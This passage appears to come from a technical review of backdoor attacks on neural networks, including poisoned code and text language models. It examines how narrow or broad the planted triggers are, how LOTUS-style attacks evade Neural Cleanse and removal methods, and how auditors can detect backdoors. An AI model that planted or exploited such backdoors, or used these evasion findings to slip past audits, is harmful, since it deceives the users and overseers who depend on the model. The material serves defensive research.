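The researchers also conclude that structural triggers interfere with each other. At 5% poisoning, models with a single trigger had an average success rate of 52.1%, compared with 31.0% for the model with all five. But each single-trigger model had 885 poisoned examples for its trigger, while the five-trigger model had 177 for each, so having fewer examples per trigger could also explain the lower rate.

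The result reverses when the models compared have equal numbers of examples per trigger. With 177 examples, a single trigger succeeded 4.1% of the time on average, compared with 31.0% when four other triggers also had 177 examples each. At 20% poisoning, the five-trigger model had about 709 examples per trigger and an average success rate of 71.2%. Single-trigger models averaged 52.1%, even with 885 examples.

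The structural triggers therefore seem to have made each other more effective, as the coded image triggers of Schneider and colleagues did. In the code model, though, at least part of the gain came from a general tendency to write payloads, which the model also wrote for 17.5% of clean prompts. An image trigger counted as successful only if it produced its own class out of a thousand.

The comment triggers were less narrow than their TSI suggests, because the TSI only tests them against one another. The researchers also tested full English sentences with the same meaning as the comments. Models trained on a single comment at 5% poisoning wrote a payload for 14.5% to 22.0% of prompts containing these sentences, although they had not been trained on the sentences.

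In models with all three comments, the response rate to paraphrases rose from 7.7% at 1% poisoning to 33.5% at 20%. The researchers interpret this as the model learning a more abstract version of the trigger. False activations on clean prompts also rose, from 0.5% to 16.5%. If those false activation rates apply to the models in this test, the paraphrases added about 7 points at 1% poisoning, 17 at 5%, 14 at 10% and 17 at 20%. Most of the increase after 5% would then come from payloads that the model also writes on clean prompts.

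All these results come from one small model, one set of Python code and a single random seed. A comment trigger is the same string every time, while a renamed function or a number written as a sum looks different in every program. The difference between 89.3% and 29.2% may depend as much on that consistency as on whether the trigger is a comment or a piece of code.

### A trigger in the wrong task

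Many users download a pretrained language model and fine-tune it for their own task, so a model with a backdoor can also be used for a task the attacker did not plan for. The new task's classes may not include the attacker's target class, in which case an ordinary off-target success rate cannot measure what the trigger does.

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *The Ripple Effect*, trained BERT and three other small language models to classify film reviews, with the word "Trump" as the trigger and "negative" or "positive" as the target class. They then replaced each model's final layer, the classification head, with a new one trained for another task, keeping the rest of the model fixed.

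One of the new tasks was to sort short descriptions into 14 classes, such as companies, athletes, animals and films. Without the trigger, the BERT model whose original target was "negative" assigned 6.09% of descriptions to "animal". When the researchers replaced the first word of every description with "Trump", it assigned 99.88% of them to "animal". The model whose original target was "positive" assigned 80.84% of them to "album".

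The attacker had not chosen either class. The likely reason is that the fixed part of the model had learned to represent all texts with the trigger in a similar way. The new head could then barely distinguish these texts, and its training did not require it to.

Testing a clean model on the same altered texts would show how much of the effect comes from the word itself. "Trump" could reasonably lead a classifier to predict a politician, but the word's meaning can hardly explain why the backdoored model classified almost every text as an animal.

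Zhang and colleagues also trained backdoors on news topics to see whether the favoured class resembles the original target. With "business" as the target, the trigger made the model label all descriptions "company", and with "sports" it made the model label 99.99% "athlete". But the favoured class was "animal" for "science and technology" and "office holder" for "world". They conclude that similar meanings are not the underlying cause, although "office holder" is less odd than they suggest, since world news is so often about politicians.

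In another experiment, the poisoned news articles had random wrong labels instead of a fixed target. A sentiment classifier built on the model trained on them still put 99.3% of triggered reviews into one class, compared with 51.8% of clean reviews.

To measure the effect without a target class, Zhang and colleagues compare how the model distributes inputs over the classes with and without the trigger. If P(c) is the share assigned to class c with the trigger and Q(c) the share without it, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is:

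D = sum over all classes c of P(c) × ln(P(c) ÷ Q(c))

D is zero if the shares are identical and grows as they move apart. For the model that saw animals everywhere, it was 2.79.

D is hard to compare across tasks. If the trigger sends every input to a class that normally receives a share q of the inputs, D equals ln(1 ÷ q). That is about 2.8 for a class with 6% of the inputs but 0.69 for a class with half of them, even though the trigger controls the result completely in both cases. D can also miss errors. If a trigger switched every positive review to negative and every negative review to positive in a balanced test, the class shares would stay the same and D would be zero.

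The effect also occurs in larger text models. In OPT-1.3B, which has 1.3 billion parameters, the trigger changed an even split between two classes of tweets to 98.8% and 1.2%. Zhang and colleagues also built a classifier for photographs of house numbers on top of a backdoored CIFAR-10 network. There, the trigger raised the share of images classified as one digit from 4.21% to 42.88%, a large shift that still left most images in other classes.

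### Counter-examples from other tasks

Zhang and colleagues reduced these side effects by training the model on counter-examples from four other tasks together with the backdoor. These counter-examples contained the trigger but kept their correct labels. The researchers then tested the trigger on ten tasks not included in this training.

For the film-review backdoor, most values of D fell below 0.1. In BERT, for instance, D fell from 0.9641 to 0.0010 on a task that sorts products into four categories. Counter-examples from a few tasks can therefore protect unseen tasks, at least when all of them involve classifying text.

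The protection was less reliable for backdoors trained on news topics. In one T5 model, D on the tweet task fell only from 1.7180 to 1.1621, and in another it rose from 0.1465 to 0.4117. The counter-examples also made the backdoor harder to plant. In one test, with 3% of the training data poisoned, the success rate was 50.27%. The rate is measured over all reviews, and about half are negative to begin with, so the trigger had essentially no effect. With 5% poisoned, the rate was 99.44%.

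The attacker still wants the backdoor to survive when a user fine-tunes the model for the same kind of task. On a second collection of film reviews, the models trained with counter-examples had success rates from 61.50% to 96.13%. If half of those reviews also belonged to the target class already, the lowest rate is only 11.5 points better than with no backdoor, so the trigger in that model had become weak even on the task it was meant for.

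## Patterns that activate a backdoor without having been planted

An activation table covers only the patterns that someone thought to test. A search can find some of the others by looking for the highest success rate that any pattern can reach within some limit on size or strength.

The results can differ enormously. If one patch in a billion made the model classify every airplane as a truck, a tester who tried patches at random would almost certainly miss it. A search instead calculates which small changes to a pattern would raise the model's score for the target class, makes them and repeats, so it can find very rare patterns. (A failed search does not prove that there are none.)

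An unplanted pattern can make the network output the target class for several reasons. The network may have learned a broader feature than the attacker intended, such as any bright red patch instead of one particular patch. The search for triggers may have found an ordinary adversarial perturbation, like the "ghost" backdoors that Gao and colleagues describe, which would also exist in a model without a backdoor. Or inputs may be easy to push into the target class anyway, perhaps because the network tends to choose it for unclear images.

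To distinguish between these explanations, a tester can run the same search on a clean model with the same architecture and the same training images minus the poison. If the search succeeds only on the backdoored model, the backdoor is responsible. If it succeeds on both, the tester can repeat it on the clean model with other target classes. Ordinary perturbations should reach most of them, while an easy class should be noticeably easier to reach than the others.

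Testing the clean model only with the pattern from the first search is not enough. A perturbation computed for one network often fails on another, even if neither has a backdoor, so the old pattern might fail on the clean model while a new search finds one that works.

### Patches made without the original trigger

Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, tried to take control of backdoored image classifiers with only the model and some test images, without knowing the trigger, the target class or the training data.

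An ordinary search produces changes that look like noise to people. To get patterns they could interpret, they put a denoising network D in front of the classifier f and used the class it predicts most often when the image carries random noise:

smoothed prediction for x = the class c with the highest probability that f(D(x + noise)) = c

They then altered test images heavily until this smoothed classifier misclassified them. With backdoored classifiers, the altered images developed dense spots, mostly in the planted trigger's colours. A person picked out a spot and either cut it out or copied its colour into a plain square. Sun and colleagues pasted the new patch onto other test images and gave them to the original classifier.

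The table shows success rates in percent for classifiers with two or five ImageNet classes. The planted trigger was a small multicoloured square. Random crops are patches cut from random positions in the altered images.

| Attack and number of classes | Planted trigger | New patch | Random crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, two | 91.60 | 98.80 | 20.39 |
| BadNets, five | 72.60 | 89.20 | 11.02 |
| Hidden trigger, two | 94.00 | 99.80 | 14.93 |
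| Hidden trigger, five | 74.55 | 82.30 | 14.32 |
| Clean label, two | 90.00 | 93.80 | 8.23 |
| Clean label, five | 58.95 | 67.90 | 18.02 |

The new patches did better than the planted trigger in all six classifiers. The margins may be overstated, because the table seems to list the best of several new patches but only one planted trigger. The random crops rarely worked, so these classifiers did not respond to just any patch.

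One would expect a broad trigger here, since the training data contained no counter-examples. In the BadNets and hidden-trigger experiments, Sun and colleagues also trained only the last layer of an existing network. The backdoor therefore had to use features the network already had, and any patch that activates the same features could work. Such a patch need not look like the trigger to a person. With a black-and-white trigger, the new patches looked like noise, yet two of them worked 88.60% and 83.00% of the time, compared with 75.80% for the trigger itself.

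Sun and colleagues also attacked 20 poisoned classifiers from each of four increasingly difficult rounds of TrojAI, a public benchmark of clean and poisoned classifiers. They did not know the exact triggers. The average success rate fell from 98.76% in the easiest round to 82.20% in the hardest. These figures cover only patch triggers, because the method cannot produce a filter over the whole image.

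In the control test on clean ImageNet classifiers, no clear spots appeared until the allowed change was tripled, and the resulting patches caused few errors. In a separate study, five people with no experience of backdoors used the method on TrojAI classifiers. Their patches worked 97% of the time on poisoned classifiers and 6% on clean ones. This large gap is good evidence that the new patches exploit something the poisoning introduced.

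Clean classifiers may still be vulnerable to some patches. The method depends on a person seeing a suspicious spot, and there is little to see with a clean classifier. An automatic search for a patch that works on most images might do better. Even this method had some effect on two clean TrojAI classifiers, though Sun and colleagues report only that more than half of the patched images were still classified correctly. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) treats "natural trojans", backdoor-like weaknesses that nobody planted, as a separate problem for detectors.

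Automatic searches on backdoored models also find patterns that only partly match the planted one. In *TrojanZoo*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured the match by dividing the number of pixels in both patterns by the number in either. With a planted trigger of nine pixels, one trigger inversion method scored 0.55 on BadNets models, which is almost exactly what a pattern made up of only five of those nine pixels would score. The method scored only 0.13 on models whose trigger and weights the attacker had optimised together, although the recovered pattern was about as large as the planted one.

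Pang and colleagues also note that backdoored models, unlike clean ones, often have a single pixel that changes the prediction on most images. But they had planted those pixels as triggers, so this result is not evidence about unplanted patterns.

### Brighter, fainter, larger and smaller

A network that learned a broad feature should also respond to variants of the planted trigger, so altering the trigger tests that explanation directly. In *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained networks on a trigger of one strength and tested them with triggers of other strengths. The table shows success rates in percent for a square patch on CIFAR-10. At an opacity of 1.0, the patch completely hides the picture behind it.

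| Opacity in training | Tested at 0.3 | Tested at 0.5 | Tested at 0.7 | Tested at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 98.72 | 99.98 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| 0.6 | 43.41 | 99.14 | 99.97 | 100.00 |
| 1.0 | 10.25 | 46.49 | 97.01 | 99.98 |

About a tenth of the test images belong to the target class, so 10% means no effect. A network trained on a faint patch also responds to an opaque one, but a network trained on an opaque patch may ignore a faint one. A simple detector would behave this way if its response grew with the patch's opacity and activated the backdoor above some threshold. Faint training patches require a low threshold, while opaque ones allow any threshold between zero and full opacity. Here the threshold was apparently near 0.5.

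The same was true of most other triggers Lin and colleagues tested, including stripes, blended pictures and colour filters. A fainter trigger in training therefore tends to produce a broader backdoor, as long as the trigger isn't too faint to learn. When the patch had an opacity of 0.2 in training, the CIFAR-10 network barely learned it, and even a fully opaque patch then worked only 25.89% of the time.

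Larger patches did not always work, however. On CelebA, which has bigger images, Lin and colleagues trained a network with a flower patch 8 pixels wide. The flower worked 99.84% of the time at that size and 99.50% at 10 pixels, but only 37.23% at 12 and 31.13% at 14, which is close to the rate in this dataset when a patch has no effect. A patch with a different picture, also trained at 8 pixels, worked at least 98% of the time at every size up to 24. A trigger can therefore be specific to certain sizes even without counter-examples to make it so. Lin and colleagues suggest that patches of different sizes sometimes overlap too little for the network to treat them alike.

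To test whether an altered trigger works through the backdoor, it is enough to show images with the pattern to a network that never learned it, because nobody computed the pattern to fool that network. One of the MNIST experiments includes something close to this control, a network trained on images with the attacker's labels but with the patch at zero opacity, making it invisible. When tested with visible patches, this network assigned about 9.8% of images to the target class at every opacity. Roughly that share of the images belongs to the target class, so a bright square has no effect of its own.

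In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2021) found that attacks with a fixed trigger become much weaker when its position or appearance differs from training, which they note is common when a camera photographs a real object. Lin and colleagues tested real stickers and sheets of translucent pink plastic on networks trained with digital triggers. These physical triggers generally worked less often than digital ones. They could succeed when they were larger or more opaque than in training, but failed when they were smaller or fainter.

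### Headbands, hats and sunglasses

Another problem with physical triggers is that people wear similar things for their own reasons. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) describes face-recognition models for ten people, with a bandana or sunglasses as the trigger. The researchers photographed people in 26 common accessories, such as masks, scarves, headbands and jewellery, and counted how often each one activated the backdoor.

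More than half of the accessories activated the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time, and headbands and hats were among those that activated it most often. The ordinary errors that a mask or hat can cause in any face-recognition model could hardly explain rates this high. The researchers trained one model for each possible target person. If a model without a backdoor misidentified every masked face, it would choose the target at most one time in nine, averaged over the nine wrong people who could be the target. If the published rates are averages over these models, the backdoor must cause most of the activations.

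The sunglasses backdoor was narrower. The 26 accessories activated it 20% of the time on average, and only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever did. The researchers traced this to three people in the clean training data who wore eyeglasses. When they removed those three and trained new models, all 15 pairs activated the backdoor every time, and the average for the other accessories rose above 50%.

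The eyeglass wearers had served as accidental counter-examples, since their photographs showed glasses together with the correct name. Removing them also reduced the number of people from ten to seven, but that seems unlikely to explain a jump from one pair in 15 to all of them. The protection was also strongest for objects like those in the counter-examples. With the eyeglass wearers included, almost none of the unfamiliar sunglasses activated the backdoor, but some of the other accessories did.

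The researchers then added photographs of people in five other bandanas, labeled with their correct names, as counter-examples for the bandana trigger. The 26 accessories activated the backdoor in the new models much less often, but some false activations remained. An attacker might choose an unusual object as the trigger to avoid this problem, but an unusual object attracts attention.

### Searches with no clean model for comparison

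In a more recent study, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, conclude that alternative triggers are an inevitable result of backdoor training. Their search calculates a separate change for every image, within a fixed limit for each colour value. In the main experiments, the limit is 32 of 255 steps. The search tries to maximise:

J(x) = −error(x, target class) + β × (position of x along the backdoor direction)

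The backdoor direction is the average difference between the network's internal responses to images with and without the planted trigger, and β sets its weight. The researchers therefore need the planted trigger, unlike Sun and colleagues. Across 24 combinations of dataset, network and attack, the networks classified between 63.44% and 100% of the altered images as the target class.

These high rates may have little to do with the backdoor, because ordinary networks are usually vulnerable to computed changes of this size. Abad and colleagues tested clean networks only with the planted triggers, which had practically no effect. They report no search on clean networks, so their results don't show whether it would succeed less often without a backdoor.

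Their comparison with a plain search, which aims for the target class and ignores the backdoor direction, adds to this doubt. With the same limit of 32 steps, the plain search did at least as well as the guided search in all 12 settings with a ResNet-18, so knowing how the backdoor changes the network's responses gave no visible advantage. On the CIFAR-10 network with a BadNets trigger, the plain search succeeded 98.18% of the time even with a limit of 8 steps.

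Abad and colleagues argue that the guided search still ensures that the changes exploit the backdoor, because the changes move the network's internal response in the same direction as the trigger does. But they define the "backdoor region" as all internal responses that the last layer assigns to the target class. This region includes the responses to every successful adversarial image and to ordinary pictures of the target class, so reaching it does not prove that the backdoor was involved.

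The experiments are evidence against the target class simply being easy to reach. When the search pushed CIFAR-10 images away from their correct class without aiming for any other, the backdoor's target was among the least common results. The attacks did differ clearly in one respect, as the plain search with the 8-step limit succeeded only 22.34% of the time on the CIFAR-10 network with Nguyen and Tran's input-aware backdoor, compared with 97% to 99% for the other three. Perhaps this backdoor's narrow triggers left fewer other patterns that could activate it, or perhaps training alongside a trigger generator made the network harder to perturb in general. Searches aimed at the other nine classes would help decide, since they should also succeed less often if the second explanation is right.

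The same problem occurs in language models. In the Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, competitors received models with planted triggers and a list of the malicious texts those triggers produced, and had to reconstruct the triggers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports that finding prompts that produced the listed texts was much easier than recovering the planted phrases, and that intended and unintended triggers were hard to tell apart.

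In one set of entries reported in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), the best run found prompts that produced nearly all of the malicious texts but were little more similar to the planted triggers than random guesses were. The run used GCG, a search that replaces parts of a prompt step by step to make a chosen output more likely. Its prompts scored 0.987 out of 1 for producing the malicious texts and 0.167 for similarity to the planted triggers, compared with a similarity score of 0.14 for random guesses.

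The thousands of other phrases that GCG found may not depend on the planted triggers, because GCG can work without a backdoor. Researchers developed it to make ordinary chat models give answers they would normally refuse. As with the unfamiliar structural triggers in the code model, the baseline needed to resolve this uncertainty is missing. Running GCG on copies of the models without planted triggers, with the same list of texts, would show how many of the prompts depend on the backdoor.

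## What off-target success does to detection and removal

A defender who receives a suspicious model can search it for triggers. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, introduced a trigger inversion method that later studies often use as a baseline. The method needs only the model and some correctly labelled clean images.

### The smallest pattern for each class

Neural Cleanse treats each class in turn as a possible target. It looks for a pattern Δ, which has a colour for every pixel, and a mask m, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Putting the pattern on an image x gives:

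x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × Δ

For a candidate class t, the search minimises this sum over the clean images:

error(x′, t) + λ × (sum of all mask values)

The first term is small when the model assigns the altered images to t, and the second is small when the pattern covers few pixels. The method adjusts the weight λ during the search so that the pattern works on more than 99% of the images.

An ordinary class usually needs a large pattern, because the pattern has to override all kinds of pictures. A class with a planted trigger needs a pattern no larger than that trigger. Neural Cleanse therefore compares the sizes of the patterns, measured by the sum of the mask values:

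anomaly index = distance of a size from the median ÷ (1.4826 × median of all such distances)

For example, if the median size is 60 and the median distance from it is 10, a pattern of size 15 has an index of 45 ÷ 14.8, or about 3. Wang and colleagues flag a class if its pattern is unusually small and its index is above 2.

All six backdoored models had an index above 3, and the matching clean models were all below 2. The search did not always find the planted trigger. One face-recognition model's trigger was a square of 3,481 pixels, but the search found a pattern less than a tenth that size in another part of the image. Off-target success helps the defender because any small pattern that works on nearly every image is enough to reveal the backdoor.

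### When no pattern works on every image

A trigger that works on only one class or partition does not meet the 99% requirement if the defender searches with a mixture of images. Cheng and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on the three LOTUS models they had trained with different counter-examples. The table below compares the results with the success rates in the models' activation tables, averaged over the four airplane partitions.

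| Counter-examples in training | Best single trigger | Best combination | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4% | 99.1% | 5.338 |
| One wrong trigger | 42.3% | 97.3% | 2.161 |
| One wrong trigger, and right trigger plus a wrong one | 36.7% | 0.1% | 1.156 |

In the first model, trained with ordinary poisoning, one small patch was enough, and the index was far above the threshold of 2. In the second model, no single patch worked on even half of the airplanes, but triggers 3 and 4 together worked on 97.3%. The index was much lower but still above 2, perhaps because two patches make a larger pattern than one. In the third model, no planted pattern worked on more than 36.7% of the airplanes, and the search found nothing unusual.

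Each index comes from one model. The drop from 5.338 to 1.156 is large, but 2.161 is so close to the threshold that the index from another training run could easily fall below it. The version of LOTUS that attacks every class, with two classes in each partition, also escaped detection; its index was 1.614.

Cheng and colleagues also compared LOTUS with seven other attacks on CIFAR-10, using four trigger inversion methods and giving the defender 100 clean airplane images. Neural Cleanse and two similar methods detected five of the attacks but missed LOTUS, WaNet and Nguyen and Tran's input-aware attack. The fourth method, FeatRE, which searches the network's internal features, detected WaNet and the input-aware attack but not LOTUS.

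These searches can miss a trigger even if it isn't narrow. WaNet applies the same warp to every image, but this moves pixels throughout the image, so a search for a small patch is poorly suited to finding it. The results for the three LOTUS models are better evidence about specificity, because those models used the same patches and differed only in their counter-examples.

### The same backdoor with different images

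Cheng and colleagues had already given the defender the victim class by supplying airplanes. In a further test, they assumed the defender also knew there were four partitions, and ran Neural Cleanse on different groups of airplanes. The overlap is the largest share any group had in common with a true partition.

| How the defender grouped the airplanes | Anomaly index of each group | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
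| True partitions | 2.587, 1.985, 2.366, 2.841 | 100% |
| Clusters of the model's internal features | 1.358, 0.699, 1.387, 0.905 | 67% |
| Clusters of the images themselves | 1.178, 0.858, 0.691, 0.832 | 47% |
| Equal mixtures of two partitions | 1.316, 0.823 | 50% |
| Random selection | 1.019 | 27% |

With the true partitions, three groups had an index above the threshold and the fourth was just below it. None of the guessed groups came close to the threshold. The model was the same each time, so detection depended on which images the search used.

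The activation rates suggest why even an overlap of 67% was not enough. If two thirds of a group come from one partition, that partition's trigger should work on roughly 91.5% of them and on 14% of the rest, or about 66% of the group. The search requires a pattern that works on more than 99% of the group. A lower requirement might let the search find the trigger, but it would also find smaller patterns for ordinary classes, so the trigger might not stand out.

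Cheng and colleagues conclude that LOTUS resists defenders who adapt to it, because the partitions are hard to guess. That seems right for partitions made by the surrogate model, which the attacker keeps secret. They did not test adaptive defenders on their LOTUS models that are partitioned by bird species, where a defender could recover the exact partitions by sorting the pictures by species.

Grouping the images also creates more chances for a false alarm. If pattern sizes followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of ordinary classes would have patterns small enough to be flagged. In one of the face-recognition models that Wang and colleagues tested, Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged 23 of 1,282 ordinary classes, or 1.8%. Scanning nine possible targets with four groups of airplanes gives 36 patterns, so about 0.8 would be flagged by chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the results for the true partitions,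 since all four indices were high, but scanning a clean model with the same groups would have given a better comparison.

A detector that examines single inputs can have a similar problem. STRIP blends a suspicious image with various clean ones. If the model keeps predicting the same class, a trigger is probably overriding everything else. On two LOTUS models, STRIP's results for 400 images with triggers largely overlapped with those for 400 clean images. Cheng and colleagues explain that blending disturbs the features that identify the partition, so the trigger stops working.

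### Searching by pairs of classes

A trigger that works on only one class is easier to find because the defender knows the classes. Wang and colleagues suggest repeating the search for every pair of source and target classes, using only images from the source class each time. They planted a backdoor for a single pair of digits in an MNIST model and report that the modified search detected it.

Results from one model are weak evidence, and search time grows quickly with the number of classes. Their search took 14.6 seconds per class on a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, or 5.2 hours in total. At the same speed, searching every pair of classes would take about nine months on one graphics processor. They propose splitting the classes into groups to reduce the number of searches, but leave a detailed test to later work.

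An attack with many target classes causes a different problem for the anomaly index, which assumes that most classes have no trigger. On GTSRB, the index became unreliable when more than eight of the 43 classes were targets. The search still recovered a trigger for every target class, and these triggers were smaller than the patterns it found for ordinary classes, but there were too many of them for any to be an outlier.

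Li and colleagues found the same weakness in models with ten triggers. They tested four detection methods, including Neural Cleanse and UMD, and scored how well each ranked backdoored models above clean ones. The methods did well when all the triggers shared one target. Their scores fell by almost 50% when each trigger changed an image's class to the next one, and by almost 40% when the targets were random.

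Neural Cleanse probably fails on these two labelling schemes for different reasons. In the next-class scheme, a trigger sends each class to a different target, so no planted pattern sends all images to one target. With random targets, a trigger can work on every image, but ten independent draws would pick about six or seven of the ten classes as targets. Neural Cleanse compares each pattern's size with the median, which would then probably come from a target class. Comparing the sizes with those from a clean model would avoid the second problem.

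### What remains after removal

Defenders can also try to remove a backdoor without finding its trigger. Cheng and colleagues tested four such methods on CIFAR-10, giving each 5% of the clean training data. Fine-tuning continues training on clean images. Fine-pruning also removes neurons that clean images barely activate. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) uses a fine-tuned copy of the model as a teacher for the original. Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) removes neurons that seem especially sensitive to disturbance. The table shows success rates in percent.

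| Attack | Before removal | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | NAD | ANP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100.00 | 1.74 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Input-aware | 99.65 | 2.78 | 0.17 | 2.29 | 1.98 |
| WaNet | 98.57 | 1.37 | 1.07 | 1.40 | 0.54 |
| LIRA | 100.00 | 2.19 | 12.14 | 2.32 | 37.91 |
| DFST | 99.97 | 22.86 | 21.61 | 24.66 | 36.17 |
| LOTUS | 93.80 | 46.90 | 44.90 | 42.30 | 34.90 |

LOTUS kept the highest success rate after three of the four removal methods. LIRA and DFST both kept slightly higher rates after the fourth, ANP, although Cheng and colleagues say LOTUS outperformed all the other attacks. Two other attacks fell below 3% after fine-tuning and NAD but kept 10% to 22% after the pruning methods.

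The LOTUS paper attributes the attack's persistence to the link between triggers and partitions, which it considers hard to unlearn. Narrow triggers alone are not enough to survive removal, though, because the input-aware attack uses a separate trigger for every image and all four removal methods reduced its success rate to less than 3%. A direct test would apply the same methods to LOTUS models trained with and without counter-examples.

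The closest available comparison is the LOTUS variant trained with slightly less weight on the counter-examples. Before ANP, its trigger worked 98.20% of the time, more often than the standard version's. After ANP, it worked 27.97% of the time, compared with 34.90% for the standard version. Cheng and colleagues see a trade-off between success and persistence. The direction of the difference fits their explanation, but the comparison includes only one model of each kind.

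The settings of a removal method can matter more than differences between attacks. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned four BadNets models for only one pass over clean images, the triggers still worked more than 93% of the time, compared with 1.74% in the table above. The 46.90% success rate that LOTUS retained after fine-tuning might therefore change considerably with a different learning rate or more training.

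### Removing ten triggers

Li and colleagues tested removal on models with ten triggers, using 500 clean images. They used the four methods above and Anti-Backdoor Model (ABM). The table shows the average success rate of the ten triggers in percent, recalculated from the individual rates because some of the printed averages are off by about 2 points.

| Removal method | Shared target | Next class | Random targets |
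|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.2 | 82.4 | 87.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 78.7 | 68.2 | 86.3 |
| Fine-pruning | 65.1 | 64.3 | 80.1 |
| NAD | 30.8 | 53.5 | 62.9 |
| ANP | 9.7 | 67.5 | 79.1 |
| ABM | 25.7 | 48.7 | 66.2 |

Each model had ten triggers, so the number of triggers cannot explain the differences between the columns. Triggers with a shared target may rely on common features, so that removing a few neurons disables many of them. This would explain why ANP worked so much better with a shared target. However, researchers mostly developed these methods on attacks with one target, so the methods may also suit such attacks for that reason.

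Some triggers worked better after ANP. With random targets, the success rate of the perturbed checkerboard rose from 39.41% to 83.55%, and that of its lookalike rose from 55.68% to 65.53%. The new rates add up to 149%, so if the targets differed, the network could tell the two patterns apart after all, unless the table contains an error.

In preliminary tests, Li and colleagues also combined an unlearning method with a second removal method. These combinations reduced success rates to 3% or less and kept clean accuracy above 90%. Many triggers with many targets may therefore have persisted because each removal method was used alone.

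### Removing a trigger that the search found

Off-target success helps less when a defender uses a reconstructed trigger to remove a backdoor. In the face-recognition model where the search had found a pattern much smaller than the planted trigger, Wang and colleagues pruned the neurons that responded most to that pattern. Its success rate fell to 10.1%, but the planted trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. Both patterns led to the same class but evidently did not depend on the same neurons.

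They had more success with unlearning, in which the model trains on images that carry the reconstructed pattern and their correct labels. This reduced the planted trigger's success rate in the same model to 3.70%. (The fine-tuned model also forgot most of the backdoor when it trained only on clean images, so the pattern deserves only part of the credit.)

In another experiment, they planted nine white squares in different positions, all with the same target. One round of searching and unlearning found and removed only one. After three rounds, all nine worked less than 5% of the time. Abad and colleagues report that computed patterns still reach the target after a defender has unlearned the planted trigger, though these patterns may not depend on the backdoor.

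### Newer defences

The researchers who designed LOTUS also tested it, mostly against defences published before 2023. They used few models. For example, they used only six LOTUS models to test two classifiers trained to recognise backdoored networks. One classifier detected three of the six, and the other detected one. Detecting three of six is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 12% to 88%.

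Several members of the same group later developed a removal method, *UNIT* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2024), based on the observation that triggers push some neurons far above their normal activity. The method uses clean images to set an upper limit for each neuron, then cuts off any higher value when the model is in use. They report that it outperformed seven other defences against 14 attacks. The two attacks they single out as advanced, DFST and Adap-Blend, do not tie their triggers to partitions.

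*TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing narrow triggers. Its attacks include triggers whose target depends on the image's original class, with counter-examples added to the training data. The defence examines inputs while the model is in use, measuring at each layer how close an input's internal representation is to those of clean images from the predicted class. When a trigger makes the model classify a cat as a dog, the cat's representation tends to start far from those of real dogs and move towards them, while a real dog's representation moves less.

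With this approach, the defender doesn't have to guess the partitions, because an attacker who uses the backdoor has to put the right trigger on the right image. However, it can't show that a model is free of backdoors before the model is used. Mo and colleagues report a precision (the share of flagged inputs that carried a trigger) above 90% and an F1 score above 85%. At exactly 90% and 85%, the detector would catch about 80% of triggered inputs. If half of the test inputs carried triggers, it would also flag about 9% of clean ones, a rate that could make it impractical where attacks are rare.

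Their attacks depend on classes rather than hidden partitions within a class, so the results do not show how well the method would detect LOTUS. Defences for language models have also begun to cover more kinds of trigger. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) includes one backdoor that needs three triggers together and another that any one of three triggers can activate, but neither depends on whether the input belongs to a particular subgroup.

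### What auditors can test

An auditor who scans a model only with a mixed set of images can miss a trigger that works on just one class or subgroup. To find class-specific triggers, the auditor can search each class separately. To find subgroup-specific ones, the auditor can sort images by known attributes, such as species, lighting or the presence of glasses, and repeat the search within each group. The LOTUS results show that this can work when the groups match the attacker's, but that finding no trigger in the tested groups is weak evidence about untested ones. Running the same scan on a clean model would show how many alarms to expect by chance.

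Testing variants of a suspected trigger can also reveal a backdoor. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studies language-model adapters with a trigger that cites an RFC, one of the numbered documents that define internet standards. The researchers tested the adapters with a set of prefixes, then removed the true trigger from the set. Other RFC-style prefixes still revealed backdoors of every strength tested, including weak ones that would otherwise have gone undetected. The backdoors responded to similar citations, so the auditor did not need to guess the exact one.

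That advantage does not extend to every search method. *SoK: Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?* (2026) examines federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model and several attackers can each contribute a piece of a trigger. The resulting models responded to single pieces, yet a backdoor with its pieces in separate corners resisted trigger inversion. The paper recommends that tests of defences report results for each piece, because a defence that stops the full trigger may leave some pieces working.

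## Theory and measurements inside the network

A success rate measures how often a trigger produces the intended class, but not how the network represents the trigger. Two triggers with the same success rate may have almost identical representations or entirely different ones. To find out which, researchers need a theory of what the network learned or measurements of its activations, the numbers its layers compute for each input.

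### Two kinds of separability

Two triggers are separable internally if the activations they produce differ consistently enough to show which trigger is present. They are separable in the output if the network uses that difference, so that replacing one trigger with the other changes the output. An activation table tests for separability in the output. Researchers can test for internal separability by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the trigger from the activations alone.

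Triggers that produce different outputs must also produce different activations, since the network computes its output from the activations. But triggers with different activations can still produce the same output. Suppose one neuron responds to a red patch and another to a blue patch, and both neurons increase the score for "truck" in the last layer. A probe could distinguish the patches every time, even though the network would classify both inputs as "truck".

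High off-target success among triggers with a shared target therefore shows only that the triggers can't be distinguished by the model's output. In the LOTUS model without counter-examples, a wrong trigger worked about 98% of the time, but the network may still have represented the patches differently internally.

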